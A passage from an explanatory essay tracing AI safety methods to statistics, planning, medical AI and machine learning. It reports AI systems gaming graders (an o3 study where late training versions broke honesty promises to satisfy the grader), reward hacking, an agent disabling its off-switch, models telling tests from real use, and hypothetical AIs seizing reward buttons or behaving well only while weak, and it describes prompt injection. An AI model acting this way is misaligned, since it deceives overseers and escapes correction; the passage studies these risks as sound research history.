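| Messages in the test | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
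| Mistakes | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Weight | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 | |
| Weighted mistakes | 4 | 80 | 84 |

The company should expect an error rate of 8.4%, rather than the 3.6% suggested by the test. It can also use the weights in training, so that business mail has more influence on the filter.

The method works badly when the old and new data are very different. If the test had included only ten business messages, each would have had a weight of 80, and a single mistake would have added eight percentage points to the estimate. If it had included none, weighting could not have corrected for their absence.

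The assumption that the right answers stay the same can also fail. A spammer who adds "meeting" to advertisements changes what the word indicates, so reweighting old mail won't help. The assumption would also have failed for the pneumonia model, because sending patients with asthma home would have raised their risk without changing their records.

AI safety researchers took up these ideas in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), which made distribution shift one of its five research problems. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then does the same in an office. The researchers wanted systems that usually perform well on new data and recognise when they don't. They discussed covariate shift, gave the formula for the weights and cited Shimodaira, but called the assumption behind it very strong and untestable.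 Checking the assumption requires the right answers for the new data, so a system could fail without anyone noticing.

This explicit citation of a specific method is good evidence of influence, but the influence came from statistics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions research on drifting data streams but sets it aside for simplicity. It covers attacks only in a list of related problems, where it cites a survey by Barreno and colleagues. Some of its authors had seen the effects of distribution shift in their own work on speech recognition, where systems trained on clean speech made confident errors on noisy speech.

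Later safety papers have kept this framing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) follows *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in separating distribution shift from the problem of giving a system the wrong goal. It adds that an AI system's own actions can change the situations it meets, so its data may shift even if the rules of its environment stay the same.

In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) complain that most writers have treated the connection between the two as an informal analogy, and they try to make it exact. One of their results relates covariate shift to choosing a small set of training data that works as well as a large one, which would let researchers with less money study AI systems. The mathematics is sound, but the result is still far from a method for preventing a robot from doing harm.

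### How language models stand up to attack

Language models have made the problem of attackers more serious because they read text from strangers. An attacker may try to talk a model into ignoring its rules, or may hide instructions in a web page or email that the model will read, which is known as prompt injection. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), prompt injection has succeeded less often over time as training methods have improved. But the *Second key update* on the report, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes safeguards against misuse as still fragile against sophisticated attacks. The report's next edition came to a similar conclusion in February 2026. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models with downloadable weights are particularly vulnerable.

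Several older defences are still in use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor models after release, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* explains. The filters work much like spam filters, and the layers matter because any one of them may fail. Developers also still train models against attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a training method that made attacks succeed less often on several open-weight models. The researchers tested it against automated attackers that had learned to beat each defence. Biggio and Roli had asked for this kind of test, because resisting an attack designed for another system is little evidence that a defence works.

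The more exact methods have not carried over well. Dalvi and colleagues could calculate a spammer's best move because the spammer had a fixed list of possible changes, each with a set penalty. Nobody can list all the ways of rewording a request. For the same reason, a limit on how far each pixel may change has no obvious equivalent in language. Importance weighting needs an estimate of how likely each input is in testing and in use, which is very hard to get when users can type anything.

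Some models have also made testing less reliable. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. If a model can always tell the two apart, the test contains no examples of how it behaves in real use, and reweighting the test examples cannot supply them.

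## Where did AI safety get its methods for objectives and side effects?

An AI system can do harm because its designers gave it the wrong goal, even without an attacker or any change in its data. Researchers in automated planning proposed a partial remedy in 1994, but AI safety researchers later developed a similar one mostly without drawing on that work. Their methods for learning goals from people can be traced more clearly to earlier fields, namely robotics, control theory and the statistics of paired comparisons.

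### Conditions that a plan must not disturb

A planning program takes a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence that achieves the goal. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) worried about plans that do damage while achieving their goal. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being.

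They gave the planner two kinds of condition. No action may break a "dont-disturb" condition, such as "every file is either still on the disk or on a backup tape". Suppose the planner is considering deleting paper.tex, which isn't on tape. It has four options:

1. Disavow the damage, if it existed before the plan began. Here the file is still on the disk, so this doesn't apply.
2. Confront the threat. Some actions do damage only in certain circumstances, which the planner can avoid. Deleting a file always removes it, so this doesn't work either.
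3. Evade the threat by satisfying the condition in another way. The planner can copy the file to tape before deleting it.
4. Refuse to use the action, and look for another way to free up space.

A "restore" condition only has to hold at the end of the plan. For example, an agent may decompress old mail files to search for a message, but it should compress them again afterwards. If it can't carry out an order without leaving a file uncompressed, the order takes priority. A "dont-disturb" condition overrides the order, so an agent that can't back up its files should leave the disk too full.

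Both kinds of condition cover only new damage. If everyone can already read one of a user's private files, the agent doesn't have to fix that. The conditions therefore can't contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Checking them also takes little computation, since the planner only has to compare each effect of a new action with each condition. Weld and Etzioni considered scoring every possible state of the world instead, but the planner would then have to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan.

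The method assumed that the planner knew everything relevant about the world, that actions had predictable effects, and that only the agent caused change. Someone also had to write the conditions. Weld and Etzioni described their paper as a "call to arms" and thought the most important open question was how to relax the assumptions of complete information and a static world.

### Penalties for side effects

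*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed side effects in 2016 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward (a numerical score) as possible. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase on the way. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but nobody can list everything that a robot might break, so one of the paper's suggestions was to penalise change in general.

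Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote such a penalty as

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

where β controls how much side effects matter. Suppose that freeing up disk space earns 10 points, β is 1, deleting a temporary file counts as a deviation of 1, and deleting the only copy of a thesis counts as 20. The agent gains 9 points by deleting the temporary file and loses 10 by deleting the thesis, so it leaves the thesis alone. But if the reward is 100 points and there is nothing else to delete, the agent gains 80 by deleting the thesis. Weld and Etzioni's planner would refuse at any price.

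Unlike an absolute ban on irreversible changes, a penalty allows trade-offs. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a ban would stop it from trying. Weld and Etzioni had used the same example to illustrate a problem their conditions did not solve, which was how to let an agent use up some resources without wasting them.

The choice of baseline matters because a bad one can reward strange behaviour:

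| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The state of the world when the agent started | In a sushi restaurant, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break as it would have done anyway |
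| What would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent avoids both mistakes, but must look ahead to notice delayed damage |

Weld and Etzioni used the starting state. This caused no trouble in their setting, where there were no customers to eat the sushi.

The other choice is how to measure deviation. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. For each of these auxiliary goals, the program estimates the reward the agent could earn after the action and after doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences and divides by the total the agent could earn after doing nothing. It then multiplies this penalty by a setting, λ, and subtracts the result from the task reward.

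Suppose the agent has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 points if it does nothing, and deleting the thesis makes two of them impossible. The penalty is λ × 20/30, so with λ at 0.67, a task reward of 1 falls to about 0.55. Compressing some old files might free up as much space without affecting any of the goals, in which case the agent would choose that instead.

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random. In a small grid world, five of these goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. They also penalised gains in ability, to give the agent less reason to disable its off-switch. But the basic version of the agent still disabled it, because it compared only the immediate results of acting and doing nothing, and the shutdown came later.

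*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do damage. It proposes adjusting λ while the system runs, to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. An earlier test of the method, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), warns developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

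### Did the penalties come from planning?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites Weld and Etzioni only in a list of earlier calls for work on safety. Its section on side effects credits a 2012 article by Stuart Armstrong on reducing an AI system's impact. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) quotes Weld and Etzioni's warning that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is a credible way to make them safe. Neither paper takes anything from the two conditions. Krakovna and colleagues don't mention Weld and Etzioni when they discuss earlier approaches, and neither do Turner and colleagues.

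The citations show that some AI safety researchers knew about the 1994 paper and were concerned about the same problem. They probably developed their similar methods independently, since anyone who asks how to stop an agent from breaking things is likely to think of comparing the world before and after it acts. But Krakovna and colleagues do connect side effects to the frame problem, an older puzzle from classical AI about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

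AI safety research did take one idea from planning with a clear citation, but treated it as a danger. Kristian Hammond and colleagues had studied "stabilization", in which an agent changes its surroundings to suit its own activities. Weld and Etzioni thought this helped agents clean up after themselves, as a dishwasher does in a kitchen. Russell and colleagues also cite Hammond's work, but warn that a powerful AI system might reshape its environment in ways that people don't want.

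### Hazard rules in medicine

Medical AI researchers were also working on safety conditions. In the early 1990s, John Fox, who worked at a British cancer charity, started a project on designing AI systems for dangerous settings. *Safe and Sound* (2000), a book he wrote with Subrata Das, grew out of this research. *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (Fox, 2001) describes the research as combining expert systems and software engineering with logic programming and AI planning.

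A hazard rule applies to treatment plans in general rather than recommending a particular treatment. One such rule is to avoid anything that worsens a treatment's known side effects. Suppose a patient taking cisplatin, a cancer drug that can damage the kidneys, develops a serious infection. A program like MYCIN might recommend the antibiotic gentamicin, which can also damage the kidneys. The hazard rule would flag the combination even if nobody had written a rule about these two drugs, as long as the program's data included the risks of each. Swartout's principle for reducing doses of digitalis worked in much the same way.

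In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Fox and Thomson list hazard management separately from careful software engineering and from checking the medical content. The distinction is useful because a program with no bugs and only correct facts can still recommend something dangerous.

Fox's hazard rules resemble later work on side effects, but his work doesn't seem to have shaped later AI safety methods. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has 170 references, none of them to him. He did have contact with AI safety researchers. In *John Fox on AI safety*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, he said his field and theirs could learn from each other. He also said companies selling tools based on this kind of research had put winning customers ahead of safety.

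### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Researchers can try to learn from people what a system should pursue or avoid, instead of writing it down themselves. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with measurements of an agent's behaviour and tries to find the reward function that the agent is optimising.

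The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose a person could walk home in three minutes across a flower bed but always takes a five-minute path around it. If each minute costs 1 point and trampling the flowers costs F points, the person's choice makes sense whenever

5 < 3 + F

so F could be any number above 2. This matters as soon as the robot meets a new situation. If the only way around takes ten minutes, a robot that has settled on F = 3 will trample the flowers, at a cost of 6 points instead of 10. A robot that has settled on F = 300 will go around. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because then every route is equally good.

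Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions are consistent with a given pattern of behaviour, then used further rules to choose among them. More data can narrow the choice but doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that a program inferring what people want also needs a model of how their behaviour relates to their wants. If a person walks around a flower bed out of habit, a program that assumes perfectly rational choices will draw a false conclusion about what the person wants.

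Researchers were trying to infer objectives from behaviour before AI safety was a field. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kálmán asked whether one could work out what a controller was minimising by observing its behaviour, and economists in the 1970s worked on inferring people's preferences. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives "inverse optimal control" and "plan recognition" as other names for the field. Plan recognition is the older AI task of working out what people are trying to do from their actions.

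### From helicopters to human values

The early applications of inverse reinforcement learning were narrow. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can perform almost as well as an expert by the expert's own standards, even if it never finds the expert's true reward function. It only has to match the expert on the features that the reward depends on. For a driver, these might include speed, lane choice and number of collisions. If the program's averages for these features are close to the driver's, any reward that is a weighted sum of them will also be close.

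Kathy Ge's slides on this paper list four-legged walking and simulated highway driving among the method's uses. In the most impressive use, Abbeel, Ng and colleagues at Stanford used a pilot's demonstrations to help a computer fly a model helicopter through flips and rolls. A formula for a good flip is hard to write because it has to balance position, speed, rotation and smooth use of the controls. Even a skilled pilot never flies a flip the same way twice, so in later work the researchers combined several imperfect flights to estimate the manoeuvre the pilot had intended.

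The helicopter had a narrow task, and a bad estimate of the reward soon showed up as bad flying. Using the same method to learn human values is much more ambitious, because a robot could copy people well in ordinary situations and still have the wrong reward for unusual ones.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) adapted the method for this purpose. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should aim for that person to have coffee, rather than try to get coffee for itself. The paper therefore describes the problem as a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is.

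They also argued that an expert acting normally isn't always the best teacher. In one of their examples, the human makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the human and a staple 0.49. A human working alone would make two paperclips, but the robot could take this as a strong preference:

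| Human makes | Robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 × 0.51 ≈ 46.9 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 × 0.51 + 51 × 0.49 = 51 |

The human does better by making one of each to show that the preference is weak. This requires the robot to understand that the human is teaching, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching.

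The influence here is as strong as it was in formal verification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modified the older method and cite the papers from 2000 and 2004. They show that the older method is the robot's best strategy in a special case of their game, when the human ignores the robot. Russell and Pieter Abbeel worked on both methods.

### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations don't help when a person can recognise good behaviour but can't perform it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare behaviour instead. Their system did three things at once:

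- An agent practised a task, trying to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
- People watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one.
- A neural network learned to predict rewards that would explain these choices.

If r(A) and r(B) are the total predicted rewards in two clips, the formula for a person's choice is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

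If both clips have the same reward, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%. When people choose B although the formula gave A the higher probability, training lowers r(A) and raises r(B). Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the 95% to about 91%.

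Only the difference between the two clips' scores matters, so adding 10 points to both changes nothing. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the data don't fully determine the reward, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

The method needed little human time. People typically answered a question in three to five seconds. The tasks included Atari games and simulated robots, and most took between 30 minutes and five hours of human work. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although a reward function for a backflip would be hard to write by hand. OpenAI and other companies later used the same approach to train chatbots.

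The formula is much older than deep learning. Christiano and colleagues credit the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same model for chess tournaments in 1929. Christiano and colleagues also compare it to the Elo ratings that chess players use today. In the common version of Elo's formula, a difference of 1 in r corresponds to about 174 rating points.

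This part of the method was taken directly, with a specific citation, from statistics rather than narrow AI. The rest came from more recent research on reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues say that their basic approach is the one Riad Akrour and colleagues tried on much simpler problems in 2012, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows a paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues from the same year. Their main contribution was to make these ideas work with deep learning. They cite Ng and Russell for the case where demonstrations are available, and describe their own system as one instance of the cooperative game.

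A learned reward can also be wrong in ways that an agent exploits. Turner and colleagues mention an agent that learned to keep a Pong ball in play indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this, because people could correct the learned reward when the agent started to exploit it.

### Models that please their grader

The Pong agent exploited its reward without knowing that anyone was judging it. Weld and Etzioni's planner could satisfy an order in a harmful way, but it also had no beliefs about who would evaluate the plan, and people could read the goal they had given it. Language models, by contrast, can know that they are in training and reason about how a grader (the program that scores their answers) will judge them.

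Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model care more about its grader. They studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They worked as follows:

1. They generated thousands of false documents, such as memos and news articles. Some said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, and others that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
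2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

The researchers trained these beliefs into the model rather than stating them in the prompt, because the model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test. They included the leadership's preference because early trials with only one preference were ambiguous. A model that learned what the grader wanted could assume that everyone else wanted the same.

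| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before reading any documents, so the documents didn't make it more dishonest. It mostly stopped breaking its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the documents then said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

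Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 also sided more with the grader on style, such as the type of quotation marks, though the trend varied between tests. The results may not apply to other kinds of task or to models with safety training, and the documents might have favoured one side in a way the researchers missed.

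In a separate experiment, they compared an open-weight OpenAI model with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the trained version.

This problem is hard to remove through training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that optimises only for the grader's score behaves just like one that optimises for the developers' goal. If the developers notice bad behaviour and penalise it, the model may only learn more about what the grader penalises.

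## Did the founders of AI safety build on narrow AI?

Some of the founders did. Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and other established AI researchers had worked on medical advisory programs, planning and machine learning before they turned to long-term risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started from decision theory and logic, and thought narrow AI was a poor guide to general systems. When deep learning researchers took up AI safety around 2016, they took several of their questions from this second group, but most of their methods from machine learning and statistics.

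### Horvitz and the AAAI panel

Horvitz had helped develop Pathfinder, the program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), he set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes.

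AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, several of whom had done important work on narrow systems. Greg Cooper had led the comparison of pneumonia models, Andrew Ng had developed inverse reinforcement learning with Russell, and Oren Etzioni had co-written the 1994 paper on plans that do no damage. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were not on the panel.

The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, give little argument for this view, though they mention that progress had been gradual and that AI scientists found its pace somewhat disappointing. One group of panellists wanted to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. But the panellists also wanted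 more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes.

The panel also wanted machines to explain their reasoning and uncertainties better, and to hand control to people smoothly. In medical AI, MYCIN's developers and the critics of INTERNIST-1 had wanted much the same. Horvitz and Selman cite no earlier research for these ideas, so the only evidence of influence is that some of the same people were involved.

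Long experience with narrow AI seems to have reassured the panel. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years after the panel, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, Selman thought, because machine perception had finally started to work. If he is right, the success of deep learning worried these researchers more than decades of work on expert systems and planners had.

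Horvitz kept the subject under discussion in the meantime. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running Stanford project of that name to the panel. The project's topics include the possible loss of control of AI systems.

### Why Yudkowsky and Bostrom distrusted the record

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. His approach was to take an exact description of an intelligent agent and work out what it would do if it were powerful enough.

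One such description is AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far. It gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward across all these programs.

No computer could run AIXI, but its definition is precise enough to reason about. Yudkowsky argued that if people rewarded it by pressing a button, it would do best to seize the button and get rid of anyone who might interfere. Developers could not have discovered this problem by studying a card fraud detector, which can't do anything to the people who label its data.

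Bostrom gave another reason in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The good safety record of weaker systems could mislead people about more powerful ones. If each new version of a self-driving car had fewer accidents than the last, people would naturally conclude that smarter systems are safer, and for cars they would be right. But a system that understands that people are testing it might behave well while it is weak and stop once it is powerful enough.

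This is a strong argument against relying on a track record, but it doesn't show that reasoning about ideal agents works better. Developers train language models on text and feedback instead of giving them an explicit goal, so conclusions about AIXI may not apply to them. The experiments on o3 provide some support for Yudkowsky's concern, because reinforcement learning made the model side more with its grader, though this is much less extreme than seizing a button.

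There is also a more practical reason to doubt that older safety methods carry over. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that software safety engineering relies on people having explicitly programmed how a system makes decisions. XCON's maintainers could look for the rule behind a mistake and change it, but a neural network has no list of rules to search.

### The 2015 research priorities

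The two groups came together at a conference in January 2015. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell and colleagues wrote with help from the participants, accompanied an open letter that attracted over 8,000 signatures. Horvitz, Selman and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser all contributed. The document divides research on making AI robust into four areas, each with short-term and long-term problems:

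| Area | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proofs about an operating system | Systems that rewrite themselves |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner with a bad goal | Learning human values |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Detecting intruders and malware | Containing a system that may itself be hostile |
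| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing a car back to its driver | Systems that don't resist being switched off |

The vacuum cleaner comes from the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. If its goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. The goal should have been a clean floor, because cleaning up the same ten grams ten times counts as 100 grams but leaves the floor no cleaner than doing it once.

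The short-term sections of the document cite no work by MIRI, while the long-term sections cite at least seven of its papers. One of these concerns a logical obstacle to verifying systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose an AI system will install a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version will act on its own proofs, so the old one has to establish that whatever the new version proves is true. If both use the same logic, the old version must prove that its own logic is trustworthy. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, makes this impossible for any consistent system of the usual kind:

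If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

A system that could prove this sentence for every P could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. Narrow AI developers had no reason to work on this problem, because their programs didn't verify their own replacements.

The long-term sections also cite a 1987 paper by Horvitz on how a program should reason when computing time is limited. For example, suppose a medical program has a 70% chance of finding the right emergency treatment after one minute of computation, 80% after two and 84% after three. If each minute of delay does as much harm as a five-point drop in that chance, the net values are 65, 70 and 69, so the program should stop after two minutes.

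Russell and colleagues list this problem in the same paragraph as MIRI's work on decision theory, because both concern the foundations of rational choice. The citation is good evidence that ideas from Horvitz's early research reached the long-term agenda, but it doesn't show that MIRI took anything from him.

*Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, still puts formal verification and control theory in the same category as decision theory and "embedded agency". Embedded agency is MIRI's term for the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

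### What *Concrete Problems* cited

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which deep learning researchers wrote a year later, cites 170 works. Of these, 106 date from 2012 or later, 40 from 2000 to 2011, and 24 from before 2000. None is about expert systems, logistics planning or medical diagnosis. About eight are on formal verification or control theory, and about 20 are by researchers at MIRI or Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, or by others who study artificial general intelligence.

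Of the 24 references from before 2000, 11 are works of economics or statistics, including a 1923 paper by Jerzy Neyman on agricultural experiments. Two more come from control engineering and signal processing, and most of the others come from AI and machine learning. Economists had developed ways to estimate one part of a model without assuming that the rest is correct, and the paper that cites them suggests using these methods when data change.

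Counting references gives a passing mention the same weight as a borrowed method, so how the paper uses its references also matters. Its section on "reward hacking" covers systems that earn a high score in a way their designers didn't intend. For instance, a cleaning robot that loses points for every mess it sees could close its eyes. The paper presents this as a more general version of "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal, and cites several of the theorists who had studied it.

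Narrow systems supplied some of the evidence that the problem was real. In one experiment, researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to produce a circuit that would keep time. The winning circuit worked as a radio, picking up a regular signal from a nearby computer. Advertising software provided another example. If a program shows popular adverts in larger type, an advert that gets a few extra clicks by chance becomes more visible, gets more clicks, and can dominate permanently.

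The theorists had identified the problem, and narrow systems showed that it could happen without superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) took three of the earlier paper's five problems and matched each with a real-world case to look for difficulties that the original categories had missed.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* distinguished its approach from both older traditions, formal verification and MIRI's work. It praised the formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system but noted that verification was often infeasible for modern machine learning. It called MIRI's work more philosophical than its own and said MIRI had not focused much on modern systems.

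The personal connections were closer than this suggests. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, had written a 2014 paper with Yudkowsky and others about programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. The Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, co-wrote the 2015 priorities, funded some of Christiano's work with a grant. The next year Christiano led the research on learning from human comparisons, whose central formula came from statistics. MIRI's circle therefore influenced who worked on AI safety and which problems they chose much more than which algorithms they used.

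### Two accounts of the field

A larger survey seems at first to contradict this. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. In November 2023, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms such as "machine learning" with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading them, they kept 383.

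They then sorted these papers by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behaviour", such as systems that modify themselves or resist correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. About 10% of the papers presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without testing them.

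The survey is good evidence that much published work on safe AI has little to do with superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about where that work came from, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mostly point out that the work's concerns "mirror" those of aviation or nuclear engineering, which shows only that they are similar.

Their method also shaped the result. Searching for "robust" brings in many papers on ordinary machine learning. They excluded online forums and most papers without peer review, where Yudkowsky's side did much of its work, as they acknowledge. They also dropped papers that applied to only one domain, which could have removed safety research on narrow systems such as medical advisers.

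*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* gives a very different account because it studies a community instead of a set of search results. It traces this community to the early 2000s and to people interested in existential risk, artificial general intelligence and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It examines how they spread their ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

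Both accounts can be right, depending on what "AI safety" means. If it means all research on preventing AI from causing harm, most of it probably grew out of ordinary engineering and machine learning. An engineer who makes a classifier less sensitive to bad data may never have read Bostrom. Yudkowsky and Bostrom matter much more if the term means the community that first used the name for research on advanced AI. A student may read *Superintelligence* and then join an AI company without ever having heard of MYCIN.

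Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the AI safety community gave up some of academia's strengths when it built its own institutions. This might help explain why safety researchers made so little use of the 1994 work on planning when they developed penalties for side effects. But the community was not unusual in this, since university and company researchers also missed earlier work on attacks against spam filters.

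### Do safety benchmarks descend from the speech tests?

The common task method, in which groups compete on a shared dataset with a fixed score, reached AI safety through machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes a set of simulated environments for testing whether an agent can explore without causing a disaster. It compares them to bAbI, a 2015 collection of simple question-answering tasks. The aim was a single design that could avoid disasters in every environment, because an agent tested on only one might learn its particular traps.

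Another of its proposals is an unusually clear link between narrow AI and safety research, because it reuses data from DARPA's speech programme. The proposal is to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and then test it on noisy or accented speech. For the dataset, it cites the 1992 paper describing the recordings of *Wall Street Journal* articles that DARPA had used in its tests.

The proposed test, however, would also measure whether a system's confidence matched its accuracy, while DARPA's tests scored how many words it got wrong. Suppose a recogniser assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 words. If it gets 900 right, its confidence is accurate. If background noise reduces this to 600 and its confidence stays at 90%, a person or program relying on that confidence will miss hundreds of errors. A recogniser that gets 600 right with 60% confidence has the same error rate but is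 much safer to use.

Many later safety benchmarks use a shared dataset and a score, and the annual competition for neural network verifiers follows this pattern very closely. Some other safety evaluations are more like ordinary scientific experiments. Højmark and colleagues, for example, designed an experiment to find out why o3 behaved as it did, and no other group was competing for a better score.

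It makes sense to use both, because a public benchmark makes it easy to compare methods but also gives developers a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. A speech recogniser tuned to a test will usually still recognise speech, but a model tuned to a safety test might have learned only the behaviour that the test checks.

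### Tool AI

Some researchers have proposed deliberately keeping powerful AI limited, as a safety measure. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI for assuming that a general AI system would have to be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Karnofsky thought that a general system could work like Google Maps, which finds good routes and displays them but doesn't drive the car. He described the difference in two steps:

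1. Both kinds of system calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data.
2. A tool explains that action and the alternatives to a person. An agent carries it out.

Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so people should expect the same of general AI. A tool would have no motive to deceive its users, and they could examine its advice before acting. Unlike Yudkowsky and Bostrom, he treated narrow AI as a good guide to general systems.

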